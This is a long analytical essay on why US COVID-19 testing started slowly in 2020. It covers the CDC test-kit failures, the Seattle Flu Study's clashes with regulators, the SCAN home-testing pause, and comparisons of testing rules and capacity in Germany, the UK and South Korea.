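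Accounts differ on where the contamination happened. Lee and colleagues conclude that the template probably got in while the respiratory virus laboratory was running quality checks on the bulk chemicals. An internal CDC email that BuzzFeed News reviewed blamed the core laboratory, which had made the template. BuzzFeed News also pointed out that N1 worked again after a deep clean of two core laboratory rooms on 16 and 17 February. Geoffrey Baird, a testing expert at the University of Washington, explains in BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* that the template's sequence cannot show which laboratory was the source, because both had handled it. Lee and colleagues had a stake in the question, since one of them, Jan Pohl, headed the core laboratory.

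The dispute over N3 matters more because N3 caused most of the failures. The HHS lawyers concluded that N3 was probably contaminated in the respiratory virus laboratory. They relied on documents and interviews with nine CDC employees and contractors and two FDA scientists. One of those scientists, Timothy Stenzel, had inspected the laboratories in late February. The FDA concluded from that visit that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the problem.

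Lee and colleagues found no contaminating template in N3. They attribute its false signals to a design flaw that let the end of the probe stick to the matching end of one of the primers. The enzyme then copied the joined pieces and broke the probe, releasing the dye with no virus present. N3 gave false signals whoever made it, but the rate was 97 percent for the kit and between 0.5 and 2 percent for the reference batch and a commercial supplier's version.

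A design flaw alone would not explain why the kit did so much worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that storing the primers and probe together in one tube made them more likely to join as they aged or were frozen and thawed. They tested kit material about one and 21 months after manufacture began and found that false signals increased with age, but they say they do not know what determines the rate.

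This could also explain why the CDC's own testing had not revealed the problem. Lu and colleagues report that none of the 185 water controls in the CDC's runs on patient specimens gave a false signal. If the true rate of false signals was 0.5 percent, all 185 would be clean about 40 percent of the time, and if it was 2 percent, about 2 percent of the time. The CDC could therefore have missed a design weakness that became severe only in the kits. That explanation is the best supported, because Lee and colleagues examined the material directly, while the lawyers relied mainly on what people told them. However, BuzzFeed News noted that commercial companies went on using N3 successfully in FDA-authorized tests, which is evidence against a serious design flaw.

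### The missed quality check

Mistakes in quality control, rather than contamination or a design flaw, explain why the CDC sent out kits that did not work. NPR's *CDC Report* describes an internal CDC review, which found that the CDC laboratory used the wrong procedure in its first round of quality control on the finished kits. When it used the right one on 6 February, the result suggested that 33 percent of kits could fail. The CDC had not set a pass mark for the test, and it neither recalled the kits nor warned the laboratories receiving them. Three officials told NPR that Lindstrom decided against a recall.

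The auditors found four versions of the quality control procedure. The CDC used one to check a small trial batch and put another in its EUA application. It gave a third to its own CLIA compliance office and a fourth to the public health laboratories. Staff used two incompatible document systems and could not tell which version was current. The auditors focus more on supervision than on individual decisions. Lindstrom managed every stage while also working on each one, and the agency's laboratory task force only passed progress reports between him and the CDC's leaders.

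The accounts also conflict on whether the CDC could have stopped the kits in time. NPR's sources said it could have recalled them before they went out, but the lawyers and auditors say it finished its checks only after shipping them. Both may be right, because the kits went first to a distribution centre, which sent them on to laboratories over several days.

| Investigation | Main evidence | Why N3 failed | Quality control |
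|---|---|---|---|
| HHS Office of the General Counsel, June 2020 | Interviews and documents | Probably contamination in the respiratory virus laboratory | CDC shipped kits before the final checks |
| CDC internal review, reported by NPR | CDC's own records | Did not decide between contamination and a process error | Wrong procedure, then a 33 percent failure result and no recall |
| Lee and colleagues, December 2021 | Laboratory tests and sequencing | Design flaw; contamination affected only N1 | Blames handling of bulk chemicals for the N1 fault |
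| HHS Office of Inspector General, October 2023 | Interviews, documents and earlier reviews | Did not determine the cause | Four versions of the procedure; CDC shipped kits before finishing checks |

The auditors wrote in their title that weak controls "led to" the failure, but they found only that the weaknesses may have contributed. They examined the CDC's management and not its scientific decisions, so their evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

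Auditors criticised the CDC for having too few binding procedures of its own. No standing rule required it to ship untested kits. It had published a quality manual for its infectious disease laboratories in 2013 but set no date by which they had to follow it, and the centre responsible for the respiratory virus laboratory had given its laboratories until June 2023 to comply. The FDA's review did not prevent the error because it assessed the data the CDC submitted, not the kits that laboratories would receive. Waiving the EUA requirement for the CDC would not have made the kits any less faulty.

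The auditors made six recommendations, including written procedures for developing kits and a way to obtain staff and laboratory space in an emergency. The CDC neither accepted nor rejected them, but described changes it had made. One was a review board, set up in March 2022, in which at least three CDC scientists who did not develop a test examine it before the agency shares it.

### The value of a second test

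Relying on one test was a separate failure. The FDA expected the CDC's test to meet the country's early needs, and the federal government had no plan in case it failed. According to BuzzFeed News, the CDC had not validated another design as a backup, although the WHO had published instructions for a German test in mid-January. Some large manufacturers were reluctant to develop tests because demand for their Ebola and Zika tests had collapsed. Hospital and university laboratories needed an EUA, and most lacked the samples to support an application.

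Backup designs can reduce the risk of having no working test. Suppose, for illustration, that each new test design has a 30 percent chance of failing. A country with one design then has a 30 percent chance of having no working test. With three designs that fail independently, that chance falls to 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

However, designs rarely fail independently. Suppose a shared cause disables all three designs at once with probability *c*, and otherwise each fails independently with probability *q*. The chance that all three fail is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³. In the table, *q* is set so that each design still has a 0.3 chance of failing overall.

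| Probability of a shared cause | One design fails | Two designs both fail | Three designs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A shared cause with a probability of 0.1 makes it about four times as likely that all three designs fail. If that probability is 0.2, almost two-thirds of the benefit of having three designs is lost, and adding a third design to the first two helps very little.

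Laboratories in 2020 shared several such causes. New York's state laboratory developed its test from the CDC's protocol, as KFF Health News reported, and obtained its EUA by showing that the test performed comparably to the CDC's. This made authorization quicker, but a serious flaw in the parts the laboratory borrowed would have affected both tests. Contamination also occurred outside the CDC. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* (Mögling, Meijer and colleagues, 2020), a paper by scientists from eight countries, mostly in Europe, attributes delays in testing to it. Laboratories that bought chemicals from the same supplier could have had the same problem whichever test design they used. The EUA requirement had a similar effect, because it kept laboratories from reporting results with any alternative design until the FDA relaxed its policy.

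The CDC's kit also shows that adding components can make a test more fragile. The three targets protected against a mutation that made one of them undetectable, but the test gave a usable answer only if all three sets of chemicals worked. If each set had an independent 10 percent chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one fault would be 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). Having separate tests protects against this because a laboratory can switch to another if one is faulty.

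The calculation assumes that laboratories notice when a test fails. They caught the fault in the CDC's kits because the negative control came up positive before they had tested any patients. A test that fails unnoticed is worse than no test, because doctors will act on its results. A country that permits more designs therefore also needs a way to check each one.

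## The Seattle Flu Study and the limits on research laboratories

The CDC planned to look for the virus through influenza surveillance, but its faulty test kits delayed the plan. Meanwhile, a research project in Seattle was already collecting suitable samples. The Seattle Flu Study, funded by Bill Gates's private office, began in autumn 2018 to learn how respiratory viruses spread through a city. People with symptoms swabbed their own noses at home or at kiosks, and hospitals passed on leftover samples. According to its *History*, the study had collected and processed more than 19,000 swabs before COVID-19. Its scientists also made their own coronavirus test, but the rules prevented them from using it to tell people they were infected.

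### Three layers of rules

CLIA certification protects patients from wrong results, including results from another person's sample. The study's research laboratory had no certificate for clinical work. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the researchers were cleared to use their findings for research but not for diagnosis.

Consent was the second limit. Under US rules for research on people, an ethics board (an institutional review board) approves a study in advance, and participants normally agree to stated uses of their samples and data. These rules protect participants' privacy and their control over how their samples are used. The study's volunteers had agreed to tests for influenza and other respiratory pathogens, which arguably included a new coronavirus, but they had not clearly agreed that the study could give their names to a health department. Regulators wanted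 a new protocol for disclosing results, and the researchers thought approval would take months.

The third layer was FDA authorization of the test itself, which protects people from relying on tests that work badly. The waiver of 29 February relaxed this requirement only for laboratories with CLIA certification, so it did not help the flu study.

### Testing without permission

Helen Chu, the infectious disease specialist at the University of Washington who led the study team, asked permission to test its swabs after the virus reached the state in January. Officials refused, but accounts of their reasons differ. MyNorthwest's *How Seattle Flu Study defied federal government to test for coronavirus* (2020) reports that they objected because the project's funding was for influenza. Porter, a participant in the study, writes in the blog post *Now playing in Seattle* (2020) that the FDA would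 not approve the tests because research laboratories ran them. Both accounts are second-hand and draw on a New York Times investigation.

On 25 February the team began testing without approval, according to The Week's *A Seattle lab uncovered Washington's coronavirus outbreak only after defying federal regulators*, which summarizes the same investigation. Two days later they got a positive result from a teenager in Snohomish County, near Seattle, who had not travelled abroad. After discussing the ethics, the scientists told state health officials, who confirmed the infection on 28 February. Later that day the CDC and the FDA told the team to stop testing.

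The ethics board took a different view. After 4 March it determined that the team could report results to participants and health authorities under an exemption for public health surveillance. Porter quotes the reported reasoning that in an emergency it would be unethical not to test and report. But the board had no power over the other two layers. On Monday 9 March state regulators, citing Medicare rules, told the team to stop testing altogether. (The federal agency that runs Medicare also administers CLIA.)

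Jay Shendure, the study's principal investigator, told GeekWire that the team and the state had found a way to continue. In an update to her 15 March post, Porter wrote that the study was testing samples again but could not diagnose COVID-19.

### The certified laboratory at the same university

The University of Washington's virology laboratory faced only one of these obstacles to testing patients, the lack of FDA authorization. It had CLIA certification, and doctors sent it specimens to get results back. The waiver of 29 February removed that obstacle, and the laboratory was testing patients two days later.

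Local doctors had been waiting three to five days for results from the CDC and now often got them the same day, Jon Hamilton reported for NPR in *Inside A Seattle Lab Now Testing For Coronavirus*. The University of Washington's *Racing against a pandemic* reports that the laboratory became the state's largest test provider, able to handle 8,500 tests a day, and did more than half of the state's testing in the first few months.

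The contrast shows how much a waiver's effect depends on which other rules a laboratory already satisfies. It also shows why regulators might prefer certified laboratories. The virology laboratory had the staff and procedures to return results to thousands of patients, which a research team would have had to put in place.

### Six weeks, or about four

The teenager's swab let scientists estimate how long the virus had been spreading. The virus picks up about two mutations a month as it passes from person to person, so the number of differences between two genomes gives a rough measure of the time since they shared an ancestor. Trevor Bedford, a member of the study team at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, found that the teenager's virus was very similar to that of the country's first known patient, who had returned from Wuhan on 15 January. He concluded that the first patient had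 probably infected someone with mild symptoms, starting a chain of infections that went unnoticed for about six weeks. GeekWire reported that he called the lack of testing "a critical error".

Researchers used the same reasoning to estimate the outbreak's size. HeraldNet's *Snohomish County was state’s ground zero, analysis suggests* gives Bedford's estimate of up to 570 infections by the start of March and a colleague's more conservative estimate of 330.

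Subsequent research put the start of the outbreak about two weeks later than first estimated. A CDC report of June 2020, *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*, dated the common ancestor of most Seattle viruses to about 1 February and left open the possibility that someone other than the first patient might have brought it. Bedford's team published almost the same date in September.

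*The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (Worobey, Pekar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first patient started the main Washington outbreak. The viruses in that outbreak all shared two mutations that his virus lacked. If he had started it, the state's samples should also have included descendants of his virus with only one of the mutations or neither. The researchers simulated 1,000 outbreaks starting from him on 15 January, and none produced the pattern seen in the real genomes. One virus collected in late March did lack both mutations, but even after allowing for it, they found it unlikely that he had started the outbreak. They concluded that a second traveller probably brought the virus.

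| Published in 2020 | Estimated start of the outbreak | Undetected spread by 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| March: Bedford's first reading, in GeekWire | 15 January | About six weeks |
| June: *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* | About 1 February (18 January to 9 February) | About four weeks |
| September: Bedford and colleagues | About 2 February (22 January to 10 February) | Three to six weeks |
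| September: Worobey and colleagues | 26 January, 1 February or 7 February, depending on the method | Three to five weeks |

The first estimate was wrong, but the error helped the public. Worobey and colleagues write that the report of hidden spread played a decisive role in Washington's early adoption of social distancing, although the outbreak may have been smaller than people thought at the time.

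### How many days of warning

Worobey and colleagues also suggest assessing what was lost because the FDA delayed approving tests of the study's stored swabs. The swabs' collection dates allow a rough answer.

Bedford and colleagues report that the team eventually tested 10,382 specimens collected between 1 January and 15 March. All 5,270 specimens collected up to 20 February were negative. The first positive specimen dates from 21 February, and 65 of the 5,112 collected from then on were positive. Even with permission from January, the team could not have found the virus in its own swabs before 21 February, six days before it did. Swabs sent from home took a median of two days to reach the laboratory, so permission would more realistically have led to a first result on 23 or 24 February, a gain of three or four days.

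That was long enough for infections to double, a real loss but a much smaller one than the six weeks of hidden spread might suggest. MyNorthwest reported that Eric Ding, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, told a Seattle radio station "we could have stopped this epidemic" if Chu had received permission sooner, but the swabs do not support that. The virus was also arriving elsewhere, and Worobey and colleagues date the introduction behind New York City's largest cluster to about 12 February.

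More swabs would have given an earlier warning. The team estimated that 1.1 percent of respiratory specimens were positive on 1 March. If infections doubled every 3.4 days, about 0.14 percent were positive on 20 February. The project had collected about 100 specimens a day up to then, so it should have expected only about 0.8 positives in total, and it is unsurprising that it found none. By the same calculation, four times as many swabs would have brought the first positive forward by about a week. The project's small size may therefore have delayed the warning as much as the refusals did.

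What the team gained by testing without approval is less clear. The virology laboratory found its own positive research sample only a day after the flu study did, so Seattle would probably have learned of the outbreak by the end of February anyway. The laboratory's finding depended on the FDA tolerating research testing and on the same university having a second team that had prepared a test.

### Weighing the rules against the result

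An FDA spokesperson defended the agency's approach, telling Defense One (2020) that valid tests prevent false results. The concern was reasonable. If 11 of 1,000 people with respiratory symptoms on 1 March were infected, a test that only just met the FDA's benchmarks of 95 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity would find about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 20 others, so about two-thirds of its positive results would be false.

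The study's test was much better than that. It found no positives among 5,270 early specimens, so its false-positive rate was very probably below 0.06 percent, assuming the published counts include any initial positives that repeat tests overturned. Nobody could have known this in January, but the team could have found out by running the test on swabs it already had, without reporting any results.

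The team also had a simple safeguard against false positives. For its first case, it passed the result to the state, which confirmed it within a day. Confirming positive results does not catch false negatives, which could have led infected people to think they were safe. The team could have avoided that risk by not reporting negative results.

Privacy and consent are harder to set aside. A positive result sent to a health department may lead to calls from officials and questions about a person's contacts. People who gave a swab to a flu study might not have expected this, and some might refuse to join the next study if researchers shared results without asking. The ethics board, whose job is to weigh these interests, reportedly came down firmly in favor of reporting. Its view deserves weight because participants often had the most to lose if their results went unreported. Only seven of the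 first 25 people found to be infected in the home-swab part of the study had sought medical care, so the study was probably the only source of a diagnosis for most of the others.

The consent problem was real, but the board resolved it soon after the first positive result by using an existing exemption. The case for CLIA certification justified a ban on unconfirmed diagnoses, but it did not clearly justify the state's order to stop testing altogether, since research results that stay in the laboratory cannot mislead a patient.

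### The home-testing project

The team's next project dealt with the certification problem from the start. The team and the county health department opened the greater Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network (SCAN) on 23 March and mailed swab kits to people's homes. A laboratory certified for clinical testing ran the samples with a state-authorized test. By 9 May SCAN had tested 12,482 samples and found 102 infections, according to the county's official account, Public Health Insider's *Greater Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network (SCAN) resumes COVID-19 testing* (2020). Of the people who tested positive, 87 percent had not sought in-person care before enrolling.

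On 12 May the FDA told SCAN to pause. The state's authorization covered the laboratory's test, but the FDA required a separate EUA to return results from swabs people took themselves. Reuters described this as a tightening of the guidelines (*US FDA suspends Gates-backed at-home COVID-19 testing program*, 2020), while the county called it a clarification. An FDA spokesperson said home collection raised further concerns about safety and accuracy (Miessler, *Regulatory Issues Freeze Bill Gates-Backed COVID-19 Study*). People may swab badly, or a sample may deteriorate in the post.

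SCAN had begun its EUA application on the day it opened and sent its first data on 13 April. It reported that the virus stayed detectable for nine days at up to 28°C, that a check for human material showed participants swabbed properly, and that more than 100 of its results matched those of other laboratories. The FDA was still reviewing these figures when the pause began.

Testing resumed on 10 June, still without an EUA. FDA policy allowed tests on home-collected swabs within a study that an ethics board had approved, so SCAN became a research study with a longer consent form. This allowed the team to return results, which it had been unable to do in February because it was a research laboratory. If SCAN had kept up its earlier pace during the 29-day pause, it would have run about 7,500 more tests and found perhaps 60 infections, or fewer if the epidemic was shrinking. People who had sent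 in samples before the pause never received their results, because the ethics board could not grant approval retroactively.

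## Testing in the UK, Germany and South Korea, and how much the rules explain

The FDA's requirement applied to the whole United States at once, so the American experience alone cannot show how testing would have gone under different rules. Germany, the UK and South Korea faced the same virus in the same weeks with different testing arrangements. But they also differ from the United States, and from one another, in industry, health care and recent experience of epidemics, so comparing the countries can rule out explanations more easily than it can prove one.

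| | Germany | UK | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could design a test | Any health institution, for its own use | The same in law, but a government agency designed the first test | The national disease agency and private companies |
| Regulator's permission | None for a laboratory's own test | None for a laboratory's own test | Emergency authorization for commercial kits |
| Who could run it | Hospital, university and independent laboratories | At first one government laboratory, later hospitals and, from April, new large laboratories | At first government laboratories, then hospitals and private laboratories from early February |
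| Who paid | Mostly the statutory health insurers | The state | The state and the national health insurer, for people who met the criteria |

Most of the UK figures below come from *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021), a joint report by two House of Commons committees, and from a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Some count tests that laboratories ran and others count tests they could have run, so only large differences mean much.

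| Country and dates (2020) | Tests a day | Per million people | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 18 January to 27 February | 24 | 0.07 | People the CDC tested |
| UK, 28 January | 400 to 500 | 7 | Capacity |
| UK, 25 January to 11 March | 585 | 9 | Tests run |
| South Korea, February | over 15,000 | 290 | Capacity |
| South Korea, 20 January to 28 March | 5,400 | 100 | People tested |
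| UK, mid-March | 5,000 | 75 | Capacity |
| Germany, mid-March | 50,000 | 600 | Tests run |
| UK, 27 March | 10,949 | 160 | Capacity |
| UK, 30 April | 100,000 | 1,500 | Tests run, plus tests posted to people |

The committees treat the UK as a laggard in testing, and it did lag behind Germany and South Korea. But in the early weeks it tested more than 100 times as many people per capita as the CDC did, although the British figure includes part of March.

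### Germany: many laboratories and no application

A team at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, designed the German test for which the WHO published instructions in mid-January. The team had no sample of the new virus, so it used the related SARS virus from 2003 and synthetic genetic material (Corman and colleagues). It also checked the test on 297 specimens containing other respiratory viruses and found no false positives. A test with a true false-positive rate of 1 percent would pass that check only about 5 percent of the time, so the team had good evidence that false positives were rare before any German patient had fallen ill. It also made control material available through a European virus archive.

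German laboratories could use this design, or one of their own, without asking a regulator. A 1998 European directive on diagnostic devices exempted tests that a health institution made and used on its own premises, though the EU has since attached more conditions to this exemption. Laboratories still had to validate their tests and follow national quality rules. American hospital laboratories worked under a similar arrangement in ordinary times, when the FDA left such tests alone and CLIA governed their quality. Germany in effect kept this arrangement during the emergency, whereas the FDA suspended it.

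Germany also had many laboratories to take advantage of it. Besides the laboratories in hospitals and universities, there were independent ones that already processed samples for doctors' practices. From February the statutory health insurers, which cover almost nine in ten people, paid for the test, at first for patients who met official criteria and later whenever a doctor thought it necessary. A laboratory that invested in coronavirus testing could therefore expect samples and payment.

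Max Roser, founder of the statistics site Our World in Data, told the Commons committees that Germany was testing 50,000 people a day by mid-March and that the UK took another month and a half to match it. His date for Germany seems slightly early. According to the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, laboratories reported about 127,000 tests in the week to 15 March, or 18,000 a day, and about 349,000 the following week, or 50,000 a day. The UK's capacity in mid-March was about a tenth of that.

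The exemption alone does not explain Germany's lead, because the same directive covered the whole EU and also the UK, where EU law continued to apply until the end of 2020. Italy and Spain had the exemption too, and the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told the committees that their epidemics took off "before anybody had realised". The exemption let German laboratories move quickly by freeing them from review, but it did not provide the laboratories or the money.

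### The UK: an early test and few places to run it

Public Health England (PHE), the agency then responsible for infectious disease, developed the first British test. The submission to the Inquiry dates this to early January, which is probably too early, because the genome was published only on 10 January. The minutes of the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, record that on 22 January a specific test was still "days away" and that laboratories were expected to be able to scale it up across the UK in weeks.

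According to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), England started with a single laboratory able to run diagnostic tests. On 28 January, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies heard that Public Health England could run 400 to 500 tests a day nationwide. Capacity reached 2,100 a day by 8 March, and the UK ran 27,476 tests in total between 25 January and 11 March.

On 12 March the UK government stopped testing outside hospitals. Contact tracing also stopped, because tracers have to identify an infected person before they can trace that person's contacts. Widespread community testing did not resume until 18 May, 67 days later.

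Accounts of the decision give two reasons. The first is that the UK was following a plan written for influenza, which called for testing to end once the virus was spreading in the community. That plan is the nearest British counterpart to the American rules, since it was written in advance for a different disease and applied by default. The second is that the country lacked the capacity to continue testing. Chris Ham, who chaired a regional health partnership, told the committees that the decision "was not about science. It was about practicalities." The committees accept both reasons. Capacity was probably the more important one, because the government could have departed from its plan but had little choice without enough tests.

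The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November, supports the same conclusion. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary, the report found that the UK had a reliable test in January 2020 and that a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity led to the halt in March.

The halt left the government with little idea of how far the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the committees that officials had to judge the epidemic from people in intensive care and from deaths, both of which lag well behind infections. Ferguson said scientists had estimated at the time that border screening missed about two-thirds of imported cases, but that the true share was probably 90 percent. That would mean there were ten imported cases for every one detected, rather than three.

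### Capacity the UK did not use

No British regulator had to approve a hospital laboratory's own test, and there were many laboratories outside PHE. Jo Martin, president of the Royal College of Pathologists, said that National Health Service (NHS) laboratories were "desperate to ramp up testing" from the beginning. They process 1.1 billion tests a year, or about 3 million a day. Most are routine tests, such as blood chemistry, that need different machines from PCR, so the total is better evidence of the laboratories' experience in handling samples at scale than of how many PCR tests they could have run.

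Research institutes also offered to help. Paul Nurse, director of the Francis Crick Institute in London, told the committees that the Crick had turned itself into a testing facility within two weeks and was running 2,000 tests a day. That would have added 40 percent to the country's mid-March capacity. But reaching 100,000 tests a day would have taken 50 institutes with the same output, all looking for staff and chemicals at the same time.

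The government put more of its effort into a few new sites called Lighthouse Laboratories, which it set up from early April with universities, companies and charities. Witnesses disagreed about this approach. Two local public health directors thought local services could not test on the necessary scale. Ham thought the government had neglected NHS and university laboratories, which might have prevented the shortage in September. The evidence best fits Martin's view that the large laboratories were badly connected to the rest of the system but were not a mistake. She gave the example of data systems that did not match.

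On 2 April Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, announced a target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. He later announced that the country had met it on 30 April, but the count included tests that had been mailed out and not yet processed by a laboratory. Dominic Cummings, then the Prime Minister's chief adviser, later called the target "incredibly stupid". Hancock said it had galvanized the system, and the committees broadly agreed with him.

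The target looks less effective when judged by testing capacity. From 8 to 27 March, before Hancock announced it, capacity rose from 2,100 to 10,949 tests a day, doubling about every eight days. From then until 30 April it doubled about every 11 days, even if the posted tests count in full. However, a high percentage growth rate is harder to sustain as the base grows, and laboratories added far more capacity per day in April than in March. These figures cannot show what would have happened without the target.

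The March growth rate also shows how hard it is to recover from a low start. Doubling capacity every eight days is fast by most standards, but if infections double every five days, the number of tests available per infection still halves about every 13 days. If infections double every three days, it halves about every five. A country in that position falls further behind even with its laboratories working at full capacity, so the testing capacity it had in February matters more than its effort in March.

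On 5 May Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked Dido Harding to run a new taskforce for testing and contact tracing, according to her evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). By June capacity exceeded 200,000 tests a day, but it ran short again in September, when schools and universities reopened. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, concluded in December 2020 that the service had not planned for a sharp rise in demand. The auditors, quoted by the committees, put the shortage down to late openings of new laboratories, late deliveries of equipment and trouble finding staff, none of which is a problem of legal permission.

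### South Korea: an authorization rule that worked quickly

South Korea did require authorization, which makes it the most useful of the three for judging the American rule. It developed its procedure in response to a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by another coronavirus. *Understanding South Korea's Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* reports 186 cases and 38 deaths in the MERS outbreak. Much of the transmission happened in hospitals.

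At first the national disease agency, the KCDC, ran every MERS test itself, much as the CDC and PHE did with COVID-19 tests at the start of 2020. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that 17 local government laboratories began testing on 30 May 2015, after a second wave of infections had begun in hospitals. Five commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. The number of tests kept rising in early June while the number of patients fell, because laboratories were still catching up with earlier need.

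Korean officials and legislators concluded from MERS that one patient diagnosed late could unknowingly infect a great many others, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. There had been no drug or vaccine for MERS, and the outbreak ended through finding, isolating and quarantining people, all of which depend on testing. Korea's emergency authorization was a response to a shortage of tests in an actual outbreak, whereas the American EUA grew out of preparations against biological attack, and section 564 still lists military and terrorist triggers for it.

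South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, the same day as the United States. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development in South Korea* describes how the KCDC picked about 20 biotechnology firms with relevant experience and called them to a meeting. It told them what it knew about the virus and promised fast-track approval. A week later the agency had a first prototype. It expected early kits to vary in quality, so it had more than 100 laboratories cross-check their results on patient samples, and it published its test methods for all the companies to use.

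Sources differ by three days on when South Korea's first test kit was ready. According to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, the authorities opened the emergency procedure in late January and were using authorized kits six days later, on 4 February. *COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the first approval to 7 February. Most likely, the government authorized the kit on 4 February and hospitals began using it on 7 February.

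On either date, the kit was ready while South Korea had only a few cases, which took luck as well as speed. Later in February, an outbreak linked to the Shincheonji Church of Jesus made South Korea the second most affected country in the world. By then its laboratories could run more than 15,000 tests a day.

The FDA authorized the CDC's test on 4 February too. South Korea and the United States authorized their first tests on the same day, or within three days of each other, so the time taken to authorize a first test cannot explain why their testing diverged. Later events explain more. South Korea had asked private companies to make kits, and four had reached the market by 15 March. Until 29 February the United States had only the CDC's test, and most of the laboratories that tried the kit could not use it.

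South Korea also required less evidence before authorizing a kit. The government authorized these four kits without clinical validation, according to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*, whereas the FDA's templates recommended 30 positive patient samples that hardly any American developer could get. The cross-checking later made up for some of the missing evidence, but authorizing the kits first was risky. By 28 March South Korea had tested 369,530 people and confirmed 9,645 infections. A kit that only just met the FDA's benchmark of 98 percent specificity would have wrongly flagged about 7,000 of the uninfected people tested. Testing on this scale is useful only if the test is considerably better than the benchmark, and in early February nobody could be certain that the kits were.

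### What the comparison rules out

The FDA's requirement may explain the slow start to testing in the United States, but there are at least four other possible explanations: officials let too few people be tested, swabs and chemicals ran short, money came late, or governments made poor choices. The UK, Germany and South Korea each offer different evidence about these explanations.

Shortages were worldwide. Martin described "very severe constraints in equipment and consumables" and said that big international suppliers had capped what they sold to the UK. A worldwide shortage cannot by itself explain why Germany was running about ten times as many tests as the UK had capacity for in mid-March, and about five times as many by 27 March. But South Korea had a well-developed biotechnology industry that began stockpiling kits early, and Germany had manufacturers of its own. According to the submission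 to the Inquiry, the UK had to build such an industry or import tests. Domestic manufacturing is therefore an alternative explanation to the rules, and perhaps a stronger one, because it distinguishes the UK from both other countries, while the device rules do not distinguish it from Germany.

Money is harder to judge as a cause of delay because it could mean paying for patients' tests or paying for capacity before anyone needs it. The UK was slow even though the NHS does not bill patients or insurers for tests, so covering patients' costs is not enough. South Korea's call to industry and insurance payment in Germany gave companies a reason to invest, while some American manufacturers held back for fear that demand would not last. The comparison does not rule out late funding for capacity as a cause.

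Narrow testing criteria are the hardest to separate from other factors, because they can result from a shortage of tests as well as cause low testing numbers. The UK restricted testing by clinical need because it had few kits and reagents. In the United States the causation ran partly the other way, because the CDC's criteria kept requests for tests so low that the failure of the kits looked less urgent than it was.

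That leaves the choices governments made. The committees fault British ministers and scientific advisers for treating PHE's capacity as fixed. Ferguson said in March 2020 that SAGE had received "very clear messages from PHE" that there would be nowhere near enough tests, but the committees say SAGE could have advised the government to get more. PHE also claimed to have formally studied and rejected South Korea's approach. After repeated requests produced no such study, the committees concluded that it did not exist. The Korean government asked industry for help within days of its first case, which seems to me the clearest difference in conduct among the three countries.

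The rules explain less of the delay in testing than their critics claim. The UK was slow even though it had no requirement like the FDA's, while South Korea had one and was fast. An authorization requirement is therefore not enough on its own to cause a long delay, and long delays can have other causes. The requirement's effect depends on what the regulator asks for and whether anyone already has a working test.

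### When several limits apply at once

A country's daily tests cannot exceed the lowest of several limits: how many tests authorized laboratories can process, how many the supplies allow, and how many people the criteria let doctors test. For example, if laboratories could run 500 tests a day and supplies allowed 3,000, but only 50 people met the criteria, the country could test at most 50 people that day.

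| What officials relax | Tests a day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| The authorization rule only | 50 |
| The testing criteria only | 500 |
| Both | 3,000 |

Relaxing the authorization rule first adds no tests, but relaxing it after another limit has been relaxed adds 2,500. Both figures are correct measures of the rule's effect, so any claim that a rule caused a fixed share of a delay depends on an assumption about which other limits stayed in place.

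The United States was in a similar position in February 2020. If the CDC's kits had worked, the FDA's requirement would have held back little testing that month. Once the kits failed, the requirement mattered much more because it stopped laboratories from switching to another test. The UK also relied on one government test at first, but that test worked, so the UK never found out how much harm relying on a single test might have done.

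Public health laboratories give the best basis for estimating how long the EUA requirement delayed testing. The CDC told the FDA about the trouble with N3 on 10 February, and the FDA let laboratories drop it on 26 February. Under German rules they could have validated and used a two-target version themselves, so the requirement delayed them by at most 16 days. The delay was probably shorter, since N1 was also under suspicion from 15 February and validation takes time. The requirement delayed the University of Washington's virology laboratory, which lacked control material until late February, by a few days. Nobody can estimate the effect on laboratories that never began work in January because they expected to need an EUA.

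At the growth rate that Bedford and colleagues found in Washington State, infections would multiply about 26-fold in sixteen days. But under the CDC's criteria, those laboratories would have had few patients to test before 27 February, whatever tests they were allowed to use.

### Differences the comparison cannot remove

Three countries are too few to isolate the effect of the rules, and commentators chose Germany and South Korea because they did well. South Korea's recent experience with MERS, another coronavirus, had affected the public as well as officials. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a 2020 poll in which people reported following public health measures more closely than they had during MERS. South Korea also had among the most hospital beds per person of any OECD member, and had added isolation wards since 2015. In March 2020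 it opened 15 treatment centres, some in company training facilities, and they took in more than 3,000 patients within three weeks.

These advantages make it unsafe to attribute differences in deaths to testing, let alone to testing rules. They matter less for the number of tests, which depends more directly on laboratories, supplies and permission. But Korea's quick authorization and its industry's readiness both followed from MERS, so the comparison doesn't show how well the procedure would have worked in a country without companies prepared to use it.

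## Emergency purchasing in the United States and the European Union

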